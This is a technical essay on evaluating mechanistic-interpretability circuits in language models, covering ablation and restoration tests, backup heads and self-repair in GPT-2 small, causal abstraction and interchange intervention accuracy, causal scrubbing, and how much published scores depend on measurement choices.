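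One can measure a route's share by ablating it in the intact model and recording how much of the effect disappears. Alternatively, one can ablate both routes, restore one, and record how much of the effect returns. These are the noising and denoising directions of activation patching.

In the paper's toy model, the AND and OR gates output 1 when they work and 0 when they don't. Ablating either A₁ or A₂ in the AND gate takes the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a share of 100%. Restoring A₁ while A₂ is still ablated leaves the output at 0, so A₁'s share on that test is 0%. The OR gate gives the opposite results. In the ADDER gate, A₁ contributes 1.0 and A₂ contributes 1.5, so their shares are 40% and 60% on both tests.

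The paper also measured pairs of edges of each type in GPT-2 small on IOI. The last column gives the sums that follow from those measurements.

| Gate | Test | Share of A₁ | Share of A₂ | Sum | Sum in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Ablate one route | 100% | 100% | 200% | 188% |
| AND | Restore one route | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| OR | Ablate one route | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| OR | Restore one route | 100% | 100% | 200% | 193% |
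| ADDER | Ablate one route | 40% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| ADDER | Restore one route | 40% | 60% | 100% | 105% |

With two routes, the ablation sum and the restoration sum always add up to 200%, because ablating A₁ removes exactly the part of the failure that A₂ cannot produce alone. Only an ADDER gate gives shares that can be treated as parts of a whole. If the two routes form an OR gate, an investigator who uses ablation can correctly report that each route explains none of the failure, while one who uses restoration can correctly report that each explains all of it.

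Most real cases probably lie in between. In the invented failure described earlier, the circuit and its complement recover shares of the failure that add up to 120%, and the shares that disappear when each is removed add up to 80%. Anyone who claims that "this circuit explains half of the failure" therefore needs to name the test used, and the claim does not imply that something else explains the other half.

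### Why search methods miss the backups

The same analysis explains why published circuits tend to lack backups. Most methods for finding circuits ablate edges in the intact model and keep those that matter. This finds every edge of an AND or ADDER gate but not every edge of an OR gate. If a greedy search ablates A₁ first, the behaviour doesn't change, so the search discards A₁ permanently. Ablating A₂ then makes the behaviour collapse, so the search keeps A₂. If the search had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. Gradient-based methods estimate each edge's effect while all the others are in place, so both edges look irrelevant and the circuit contains neither.

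Faithfulness doesn't penalise a circuit for including only one edge of an OR gate. According to the paper, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. It therefore leaves out the other OR edges, which serve as backups. The paper also says that the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate.

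The paper's remedy is to run each search in both directions and combine the results. On IOI, the researchers removed 500-edge circuits from GPT-2 small and measured the remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy means the circuit was more complete. Combining the two directions lowered the remaining accuracy from 61% to 38% for a gradient method, from 55% to 43% for a method that learns which edges to keep, and from 53% to 51% for a greedy search. Most of the gain came from the restoring direction, which alone left 41%, 43% and 51% respectively. Averaged over the three methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the improvement.

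In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, while AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. The method labels an edge AND if only the ablating search finds it, OR if only the restoring search does, and ADDER if both do. These labels are approximate, because if one search keeps more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabeled. The scheme also cannot identify other arrangements, such as XOR, in which exactly one of two routes must be active, a limitation stated in the paper.

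### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now measure the removal effect instead of searching over subsets. This is the same as testing the incompleteness score for one subset, the whole circuit. If the circuit is complete, the model without it should do no better than an empty circuit.

The removal test's main advantage is stability. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* computed both measures over five runs of each search method. With five sampled subsets, the incompleteness score of the greedy method's circuits averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6. With thirty subsets, the standard deviation fell to 0.6. The removal test's standard deviation was 0.13. The two measures are on different scales, so only their spread is comparable.

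The removal test detects backups missing from the circuit, because they keep working when the circuit is removed. It does not detect missing parts of an AND gate, because disabling one part is enough to stop the behaviour. It also does not cover partial knockouts, such as those on which the IOI circuit failed. Researchers therefore report it together with faithfulness.

Korznikov and colleagues did this for circuits of every size from 1 to 50 neurons in their sparse transformer. They used 16 prompts, including the one about Jack looking for something to eat. A median of 12 neurons recovered 95% of the predicted word's probability, and 15 of the 16 prompts reached that level. With 20 neurons, the median circuit recovered all of the probability, but removing that circuit still left 12%.

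The gap was much larger for some prompts. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons recovered 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left 90.5% of it. Twenty neurons recovered all of it, but removing them still left 62.5%, and removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never brought it down to 20%. The model evidently has several routes to "mirror", and someone who measured only faithfulness would have stopped at three neurons.

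Korznikov and colleagues conclude that faithfulness saturates faster than completeness, but their results for individual prompts are more mixed. With thresholds of 95% recovery for faithfulness and 80% removal for completeness, faithfulness reached its threshold with fewer neurons on six prompts, completeness did on nine, and one was a tie. For "The baby dropped her toy and started to", removing three neurons took away at least 80% of the probability of "cry", but recovering 95% of it took 15 neurons, as one would expect if the neurons have to work together. The 80% threshold is also easier to reach, which helps explain why removal so often came first. Neither score predicts the other, but which threshold is reached first hints at whether the mechanism is redundant.

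### Self-repair

Self-repair is when a model compensates for an ablation, as GPT-2 small does when its name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head contributed to this repair by comparing its effect on the logit difference before and after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. They had been suppressing the correct name, and they suppressed it less once the name movers were gone. Other heads had no large negative effect beforehand but began to contribute afterwards.

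Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for it across the full range of text that models train on, ablating individual heads on the 2% of tokens where each had the largest direct effect. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and varied in amount from head to head.

Backups are hard to find because a completely dormant one looks the same as an irrelevant component while the model is intact. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups roughly tripled. Removing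 the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the ranking did so only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The method thus identifies backups for the particular components removed, rather than heads that matter whenever the model is damaged. Its main limitation is that the researcher must already know which components to remove.

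Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the heads they found makes a circuit more complete. They removed a single K, the three name movers, from both the circuit and the model and compared how much each lost. The circuit without backups had an incompleteness score of 0.47. Adding their eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, below the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Adding eight heads chosen instead only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, but knocking out those heads changed the model's output very differently from knocking out the known backups. A low incompleteness score for one K can therefore come from adding the wrong components.

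The evidence beyond GPT-2 small is weaker. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed a circuit better than adding random ones, but in three of them it did no better than adding the next heads of the same type. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests with different circuits, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values between their activation on a true statement and their activation on the matching false one, and measured how later components responded. The responses followed a straight line, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing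 until the signal falls below some level and then start working. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Lines fitted to three values predicted the responses at values in between fairly well.

On this account, self-repair happens when opposition that was already present is removed. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed this pattern, all of them counterweights, but three did not. The main results also come from one task and from components selected because their outputs relate to truth or falsity. The account fits the negative heads well and is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more of the name movers steadily increased the backups' response.

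If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many of the components that completeness requires already affect the output when the model fails, so they belong in an account of the failure even if nobody intends to ablate anything. They can also make ablation understate a circuit's contribution. Suppose a circuit shifts the logit difference towards John, and other components respond by shifting it back. Ablating the circuit also weakens this response, so the logit difference falls by less than the circuit was contributing. Before dismissing a circuit because its removal changes little, an investigator should look for components whose effects on the logit difference rose after the ablation, then ablate the circuit again while holding those components at their original activations.

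## Whether the stated algorithm predicts the model under intervention

Recovery, removal, completeness and minimality all test which parts of a model matter for a failure, but not what those parts compute. Suppose two researchers find the same circuit behind GPT-2 small's mistaken answer "John", but one thinks the circuit repeats the most recent name and the other thinks it repeats the most frequent one. Both accounts get the same ablation scores because they name the same components. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) argues more generally that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

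Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level fact about a network, including every weight. They lack an account that people can understand and a way to check that it is true of the network, and more detail about the components would not provide either. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated system. The basic test is to change one step of the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and see whether the two still give the same output.

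### Making the same swap in the algorithm and the network

The test requires the algorithm to be written as a high-level causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. It also requires an alignment, which pairs each intermediate variable with some part of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, researchers record the value that one intermediate variable takes on a source input, then run a base input with the variable fixed at that value. They do this once in the algorithm and once in the network. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions whose output the algorithm predicts correctly. Unlike F, which measures how far a quantity such as the logit difference moves, IIA only counts whether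 the final answers match.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm takes two inputs and outputs true only if both are true. Its variable V₁ copies the first input and V₂ copies the second. The network has two hidden units, H₁ and H₂, which the alignment pairs with V₁ and V₂. Writing true as 1 and false as 0:

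H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network answers true if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is above zero.

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | False |

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose we use (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap the first variable. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the output is true. In the network, H₁ becomes 0.45 and H₂ stays at 0.50, which gives −0.05, so the output is false.

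With four possible bases, four possible sources and two variables, there are 32 swaps. The network matches the algorithm on 26 of them, so its IIA is 81.25%. That is only 6.25 percentage points more than a network would score by always answering false, because the algorithm outputs true after only eight of the swaps. The real network matches just two of those eight, and in both the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

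The mismatches occur because each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input, and the network's output exceeds zero only when both of these small contributions are present. The algorithm treats the two inputs as separate variables, and the only way to test this is to change one without the other, even though no input produces the resulting combination of an H₁ of 0.45 and an H₂ of 0.50. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network on the mismatched swap. A single update raised its IIA to 100% and left its answers to the four inputs unchanged, so two networks can behave identically even though the algorithm describes only one of them.

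### Searching for the variables

A low score can also mean that the researcher looked for a variable in the wrong place. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe another network that computes the same function, but its hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Each unit is a blend of both inputs, so swapping single units gives the wrong results. If one rotates the activations back, swaps a coordinate and undoes the rotation, every swap gives the result the algorithm predicts.

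Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent. It starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's output as often as possible.

The method reached 100% IIA on two small tasks. In one, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, and the researchers aligned a variable for the relation between the two words (*dog* implies *mammal*, for instance). Closer inspection showed that the aligned activations held the identities of the two words, not their relation. The swaps had still worked because the two words determine their relation. So even with a perfect score, it can be unclear whether the network has already computed a variable at that point or only stored what it needs to compute it later.

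*Interpretability at Scale* took the search to a much larger model in 2023. The model was Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. *Interpretability at Scale* compares four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

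| Algorithm | Aligned variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits, as a single unit | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

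The researchers accepted the first two algorithms, which are compatible because the first is a less detailed version of the second. They rejected the other two. A score of 0.72 is only 0.12 above its random-rotation baseline, whereas 0.90 is 0.40 above its own. The alignment also transferred to new prompts. After a search using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, IIA was 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51.

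Alpaca is now an old and weak model, but the method is still in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, relies on it to argue that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Causal scrubbing

IIA usually tests one or two variables at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to test every part of an explanation at once. The method replaces as many activations as the explanation allows and measures how well the model still works.

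One of its examples is a model that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B represents whether the second is, and component D represents whether at least one of them is. Component C does not matter. The procedure is:

1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. Wherever the hypothesis gives a component a meaning, pick another random input that has the same value for it. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is also above 3, so A's activation can come from that input.
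3. Where the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, like C, take its activation from any random input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each of the meaningful components, and so on back to the start of the model. A single run can end up mixing activations from dozens of inputs.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

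Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct, whereas interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the output in a way the hypothesis predicts.

The score has the same form as F, with loss as the measure. The zero point is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so that the model's outputs have nothing to do with them:

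loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. The first claim was that three attention heads carry the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The second claim described how the first two heads get their information, and the third claim described how the last head does. Testing the first and second claims together recovered 88% of the loss, testing the first and third recovered 84%, and testing all three recovered 72%.

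A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so any inaccuracy lowers the score more. The lower figure for the full set therefore does not make it a worse explanation. A hypothesis that the output simply depends on the entire input would permit no replacements and would score 100%. Loss recovered is hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the hypothesis is.

The second test examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The simple textbook account recovered only 35%. A revised account, in which the heads can compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by additional paths, recovered 86%.

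Redwood Research states that a false hypothesis can pass. This can happen when the hypothesis leaves out components that oppose the behaviour. A model may have a rule of thumb that usually works, and other components that suppress it where it would go wrong. On prompts where the rule works, those components only do harm. Scrubbing them improves the model's performance, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis has also missed something useful. The negative heads in the IOI circuit are examples of such components.

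Second, the model may perform better by chance, because independently replacing two activations that normally vary together can make their sum less variable. Third, causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the dataset. If every failing prompt is both long and about medicine, an account based on length will score exactly as well as one based on the subject. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most, which would expose some of the omissions.

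The final score is also an average, so, like a matching error rate, it does not show that the mistakes are the same. In a comment some months after publication, one author regretted having thought they could interpret these percentages and wrote that they no longer knew what the numbers meant. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but thought the actual scores were too low.

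### What an IIA of 80% can hide

An IIA of 80% might mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right about some inputs and useless for the rest. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, take pairs of inputs and swap the aligned activations in both directions. They link two inputs if the algorithm predicts both results. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to each group.

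Their simplest case is a copy of GPT-2 small that they trained to work out "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. A search for the final answer found a candidate location partway through the model, with an IIA of about 0.78. In one group of inputs, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. In the other, "A and B" was true, so the answer was true whatever C was. Swaps within either group worked, but swaps between the groups often failed because the location held C rather than the final answer.

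A, B and C are each true half the time. If a location carries C perfectly and nothing else, the mistaken claim that it carries the final answer will still predict about 81% of swaps. An IIA of around 80% can therefore come from a wrong claim about what the model has stored.

The pattern also appears in models that were not trained for the purpose. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, read lists of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled a cup. Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last, but mostly failed for the six in between.

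In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues examined a set of activations meant to represent the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and also among Spanish-speaking ones. When two cities share a language, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that has no effect still counts as a success. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the activations separate a few large language groups and do not represent language in general. An investigator who finds a group with a high IIA should check that the swaps within it were supposed to change the answer.

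This matters a great deal when an explanation breaks on the inputs where the model fails. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only 0.7% of ordinary IOI prompts. An algorithm could mispredict every swap that uses one of those prompts as its base, predict all the others correctly, and have an IIA of 99.3%. Bucketing as published would not reveal this, because its first step discards every input that the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues do this to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model. Explaining the model's failures would require restoring those inputs and reporting their IIA separately.

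For the algorithm that checks both limits, *Interpretability at Scale* reports an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca got right and 0.71 on 1,000 inputs that it got wrong. The paper suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right answer in the second.

That may be so, but 0.71 is weak evidence for it. With only two possible answers, a swap that has no effect on Alpaca can still count as a match. Suppose Alpaca wrongly says no, and a swap should change the correct answer from yes to no. If Alpaca ignores the swap, it will still say no, which is now the expected answer. The score would be more informative if reported with the share of swaps that were supposed to change the answer.

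*Interpretability at Scale* notes that IIA can reach 100% for a model that makes mistakes, but only if the algorithm accounts for them, which none of these four does. For Alpaca, such an algorithm might compare only whole dollars. Given a range of $1.30 to $8.55, it would wrongly accept $8.70. Researchers could test this algorithm with the usual swaps.

### Alignments that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only considers rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily complicated reversible map can align practically any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, with perfect IIA. The main conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable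 and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

The reason is roughly that, if the activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough map can recover that input and compute the algorithm's variable by itself. After a swap, the map can output whatever activations make the network produce the predicted answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

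Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for IOI had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size, even though these models could not do the task. In the largest model, the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once that model was fully trained.

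The first of two main replies is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and say the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, they measured IIA on held-out examples, so simple memorisation does not explain their experimental results. They could not always learn the map, though. On one of their smaller tasks, IIA for one of the three algorithms stayed around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the map was not powerful enough.

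The other reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences of symbols. This evidence makes linearity a reasonable assumption for language models, but an IIA obtained with linear maps still depends on that assumption. Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers also have not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation.

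Linear searches also need controls. *Interpretability at Scale* reports that the same search on an untrained LLaMA reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The search even found activations that pushed this untrained model towards answering "dog" or "give" instead of yes or no. When the prompts were changed, the untrained model's IIA fell to 0% on every check, while Alpaca's held up. Anyone reporting an IIA for a failure should therefore choose the type of map in advance, repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, and test the result on prompts with different wording.

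### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A linear swap can produce the predicted output in a trained model and still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that swapping part of an activation can change the output as if a feature had changed, when the swap has actually activated a normally dormant pathway.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. The second can affect the output but is always 0 when the model runs normally. Swapping either coordinate by itself doesn't change the output. But swapping along the diagonal between them, from a source of (1, 0) into a base of (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The difference in the unused coordinate has changed the one that affects the output, and the model responds as if the feature had appeared. A search for the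 direction with the highest IIA could easily settle on this diagonal.

A swap that activates a dormant pathway may correct a model's wrong answer and so appear to locate the source of the mistake, even though that pathway played no part in the original error.

The paper concludes that researchers need further evidence before claiming that a part of an activation is faithful, not that they should stop patching parts of activations. Several of the developers of distributed alignment search disputed the paper's argument in a 2024 reply. *Parasite Features* (2026) is a more recent paper on spurious pathways in causal abstraction. In the two-coordinate example, it is enough to split the direction into the part that later components use and the part that they ignore, then swap only the first. If the effect disappears, the original swap was working through a pathway that the model does not normally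 use.

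## How far the scores depend on the way they are measured

The published score of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one way of running the test. Miller and colleagues ran the test in several other reasonable ways, and the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%. A score of 87% is therefore not enough to show that a circuit explains 87% of a failure, because the score also depends on how the test is run.

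### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test in terms of six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Choice behind the 87% | Effect of changing it for IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Heads | No result |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Much higher with edges |
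| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt | Average | Lower with another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions | Lower with all positions |
| Direction | Remove clean activations, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove | No result |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | No result |

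Ablating whole paths is finer-grained than ablating nodes or edges. Causal scrubbing works this way, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ablating them usually takes too much computation.

Ablating or restoring either the circuit or its complement gives four different tests. The two familiar ones ablate activations on a clean prompt. The other two restore clean activations on a corrupted prompt, which should bring the behaviour back if done in the circuit but not if done in the complement.

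Wang and colleagues specified in their hypothesis the connections between heads and the token positions at which each head matters, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the score rose substantially. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another three-name prompt instead of an average, although the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. It also fell when they ignored token positions. The test closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections and takes token positions into account, gave a median score well above 100%.

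The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per sentence template. The score was higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than for those that mention it second.

Other circuits' scores depend just as much on the method of measurement. The Docstring circuit, found in a small four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. In tests that ablated edges, it scored far better when activations were replaced with averages than with activations from another prompt.

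*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running a circuit made of edges. The strict way keeps only the edges that the search selected. The loose way keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and it raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The finer test, which keeps only selected edges, gave the lower score here but the higher score for IOI, so there is no standard correction for converting a score on whole components into a score on edges.

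### How the ablation partly defines the task

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so nobody can say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used toy models whose workings are fully known because they are compiled from short programs. The compiler, Tracr, converts each program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

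The model has a connection from its input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this connection only to learn the position of each token. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. With zero ablation, removing the connection deletes the position information, so the model fails. The connection belongs in the circuit.
2. With activations from another string, the position information stays the same, because the third token is third in every string. Removing the connection changes nothing, so it does not belong in the circuit.

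Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the circuit fully. But those methods used activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues stopped counting such connections as part of the correct circuit and adapted all three methods to work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

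They conclude that the best circuit depends on the choice of ablation as well as the set of prompts. For IOI, zero ablation destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. These are different tasks, and both are reasonable to study.

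The replacement value also determines the score of a useless circuit. In another task, a model names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. If every component is set to its average, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. If every activation is taken from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because the replacement activations lead it to a wrong answer. An accuracy of 33% is therefore better than a useless circuit's score only on the second test.

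A circuit's score for a failure also depends on which prompts supply the replacement activations. Suppose a model recommends a dangerously high dose of a medicine. If the replacement activations come from other questions about doses, any component that responds the same way to all such questions keeps working, so the circuit need not include it. The score then measures how well the circuit explains why the model chose the wrong number. If the replacements come from unrelated text, the score also measures how well the circuit explains why the model named a dose at all instead of telling the user to ask a pharmacist. The two scores could differ widely and both be correct.

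### Averaging before or after dividing

Even with all six choices fixed, there are two ways to combine prompts into one percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided:

ratio of averages = average(circuit) / average(model)

One can also compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages:

average of ratios = average(circuit / model)

A circuit's score can depend on how it is averaged over prompts. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit difference on the first is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.0, which is 75%. On the second, the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.0, which is 200%. The average of the ratios is 137.5%, while the ratio of the averages is 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores from the average of ratios for the IOI circuit.

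The ratio of averages weights each prompt in proportion to the model's logit difference, so prompts where that difference is near zero have little effect on the score. In the average of ratios, those same prompts can dominate. For example, a prompt where the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.0 scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found several IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

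This matters for failures because in many of them the model scores the wrong answer only slightly above the right one. The logit difference is then close to zero, so the prompt has little effect on the ratio of averages and may make the average of ratios meaningless. For such prompts it is better to report the two logit differences without dividing them.

Even without the outliers, scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good average may partly come from overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. They recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

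### Searching for the worst prompts

An average score can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely, so *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for such prompts. For each of three published circuits, it pairs each of 1,000 ordinary task prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, and measures the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all one million pairs.

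| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

(The greater-than circuit completes the sentences about the years a war began and ended.) A divergence of 14.64 means, roughly, that the circuit gives the model's answer a probability more than a million times lower than the model does. It came from an ordinary-looking prompt, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model correctly predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction is "them".

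Six of the ten worst IOI pairings involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some normally dormant parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. That may be part of the explanation, but the other four pairings involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the replacement sentence contains only men's names, so gender may matter too. The published account of IOI doesn't mention objects or gender, and the average score gave no reason to investigate either.

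The way sentences are paired may make the test unfairly hard. A sentence about a kiss could receive activations from one about a drink, whereas the original researchers kept the place and object the same in both sentences. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso restored the original pairing, the circuits did better on average, but the worst IOI case was 15.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5.6 before. In some of the worst cases, the circuit wrongly repeated the giver's name with high confidence while the model answered correctly.

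The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice was the same as the model's. Those cases scored worst because the original year was late in the century, as in 1694, which leaves very few valid endings, while the replacement year ended in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

Sampling can miss the worst case, but the largest divergence in a random sample still gives a probable upper bound for most cases. The chance that 59 independent samples all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. So, with about 95% confidence, the largest divergence among 59 samples is at least as large as the divergence on 95% of all cases. A bound for the 99th percentile takes about 1,000 samples under the settings uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used.

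A bound on the 99th percentile may still not cover the incident. GPT-2 small makes errors on only 0.7% of IOI prompts, so every error could fall within the 1% that the bound leaves out. When the incident is known, it is better to keep its prompt fixed, vary the replacement prompts, and report the whole range of scores.

### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

There is no set threshold for judging whether a score of 87%, or a divergence of 5.15, is good enough. Shi and colleagues try to supply one with hypothesis tests, in which a researcher rejects a statement, the null hypothesis, if the observed data would be very unlikely were it true. They wrote null hypotheses for three properties that an ideal circuit would have, and tested them on four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of them, the induction circuit from a two-layer model, continues a sequence that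 appeared earlier in the text.

| Property | Null hypothesis | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour preservation | On a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Localisation | Without the circuit, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
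| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing most irrelevant edges | Passes | Mixed | Fails | Fails |

Two circuits in compiled Tracr models passed all three tests, as they should.

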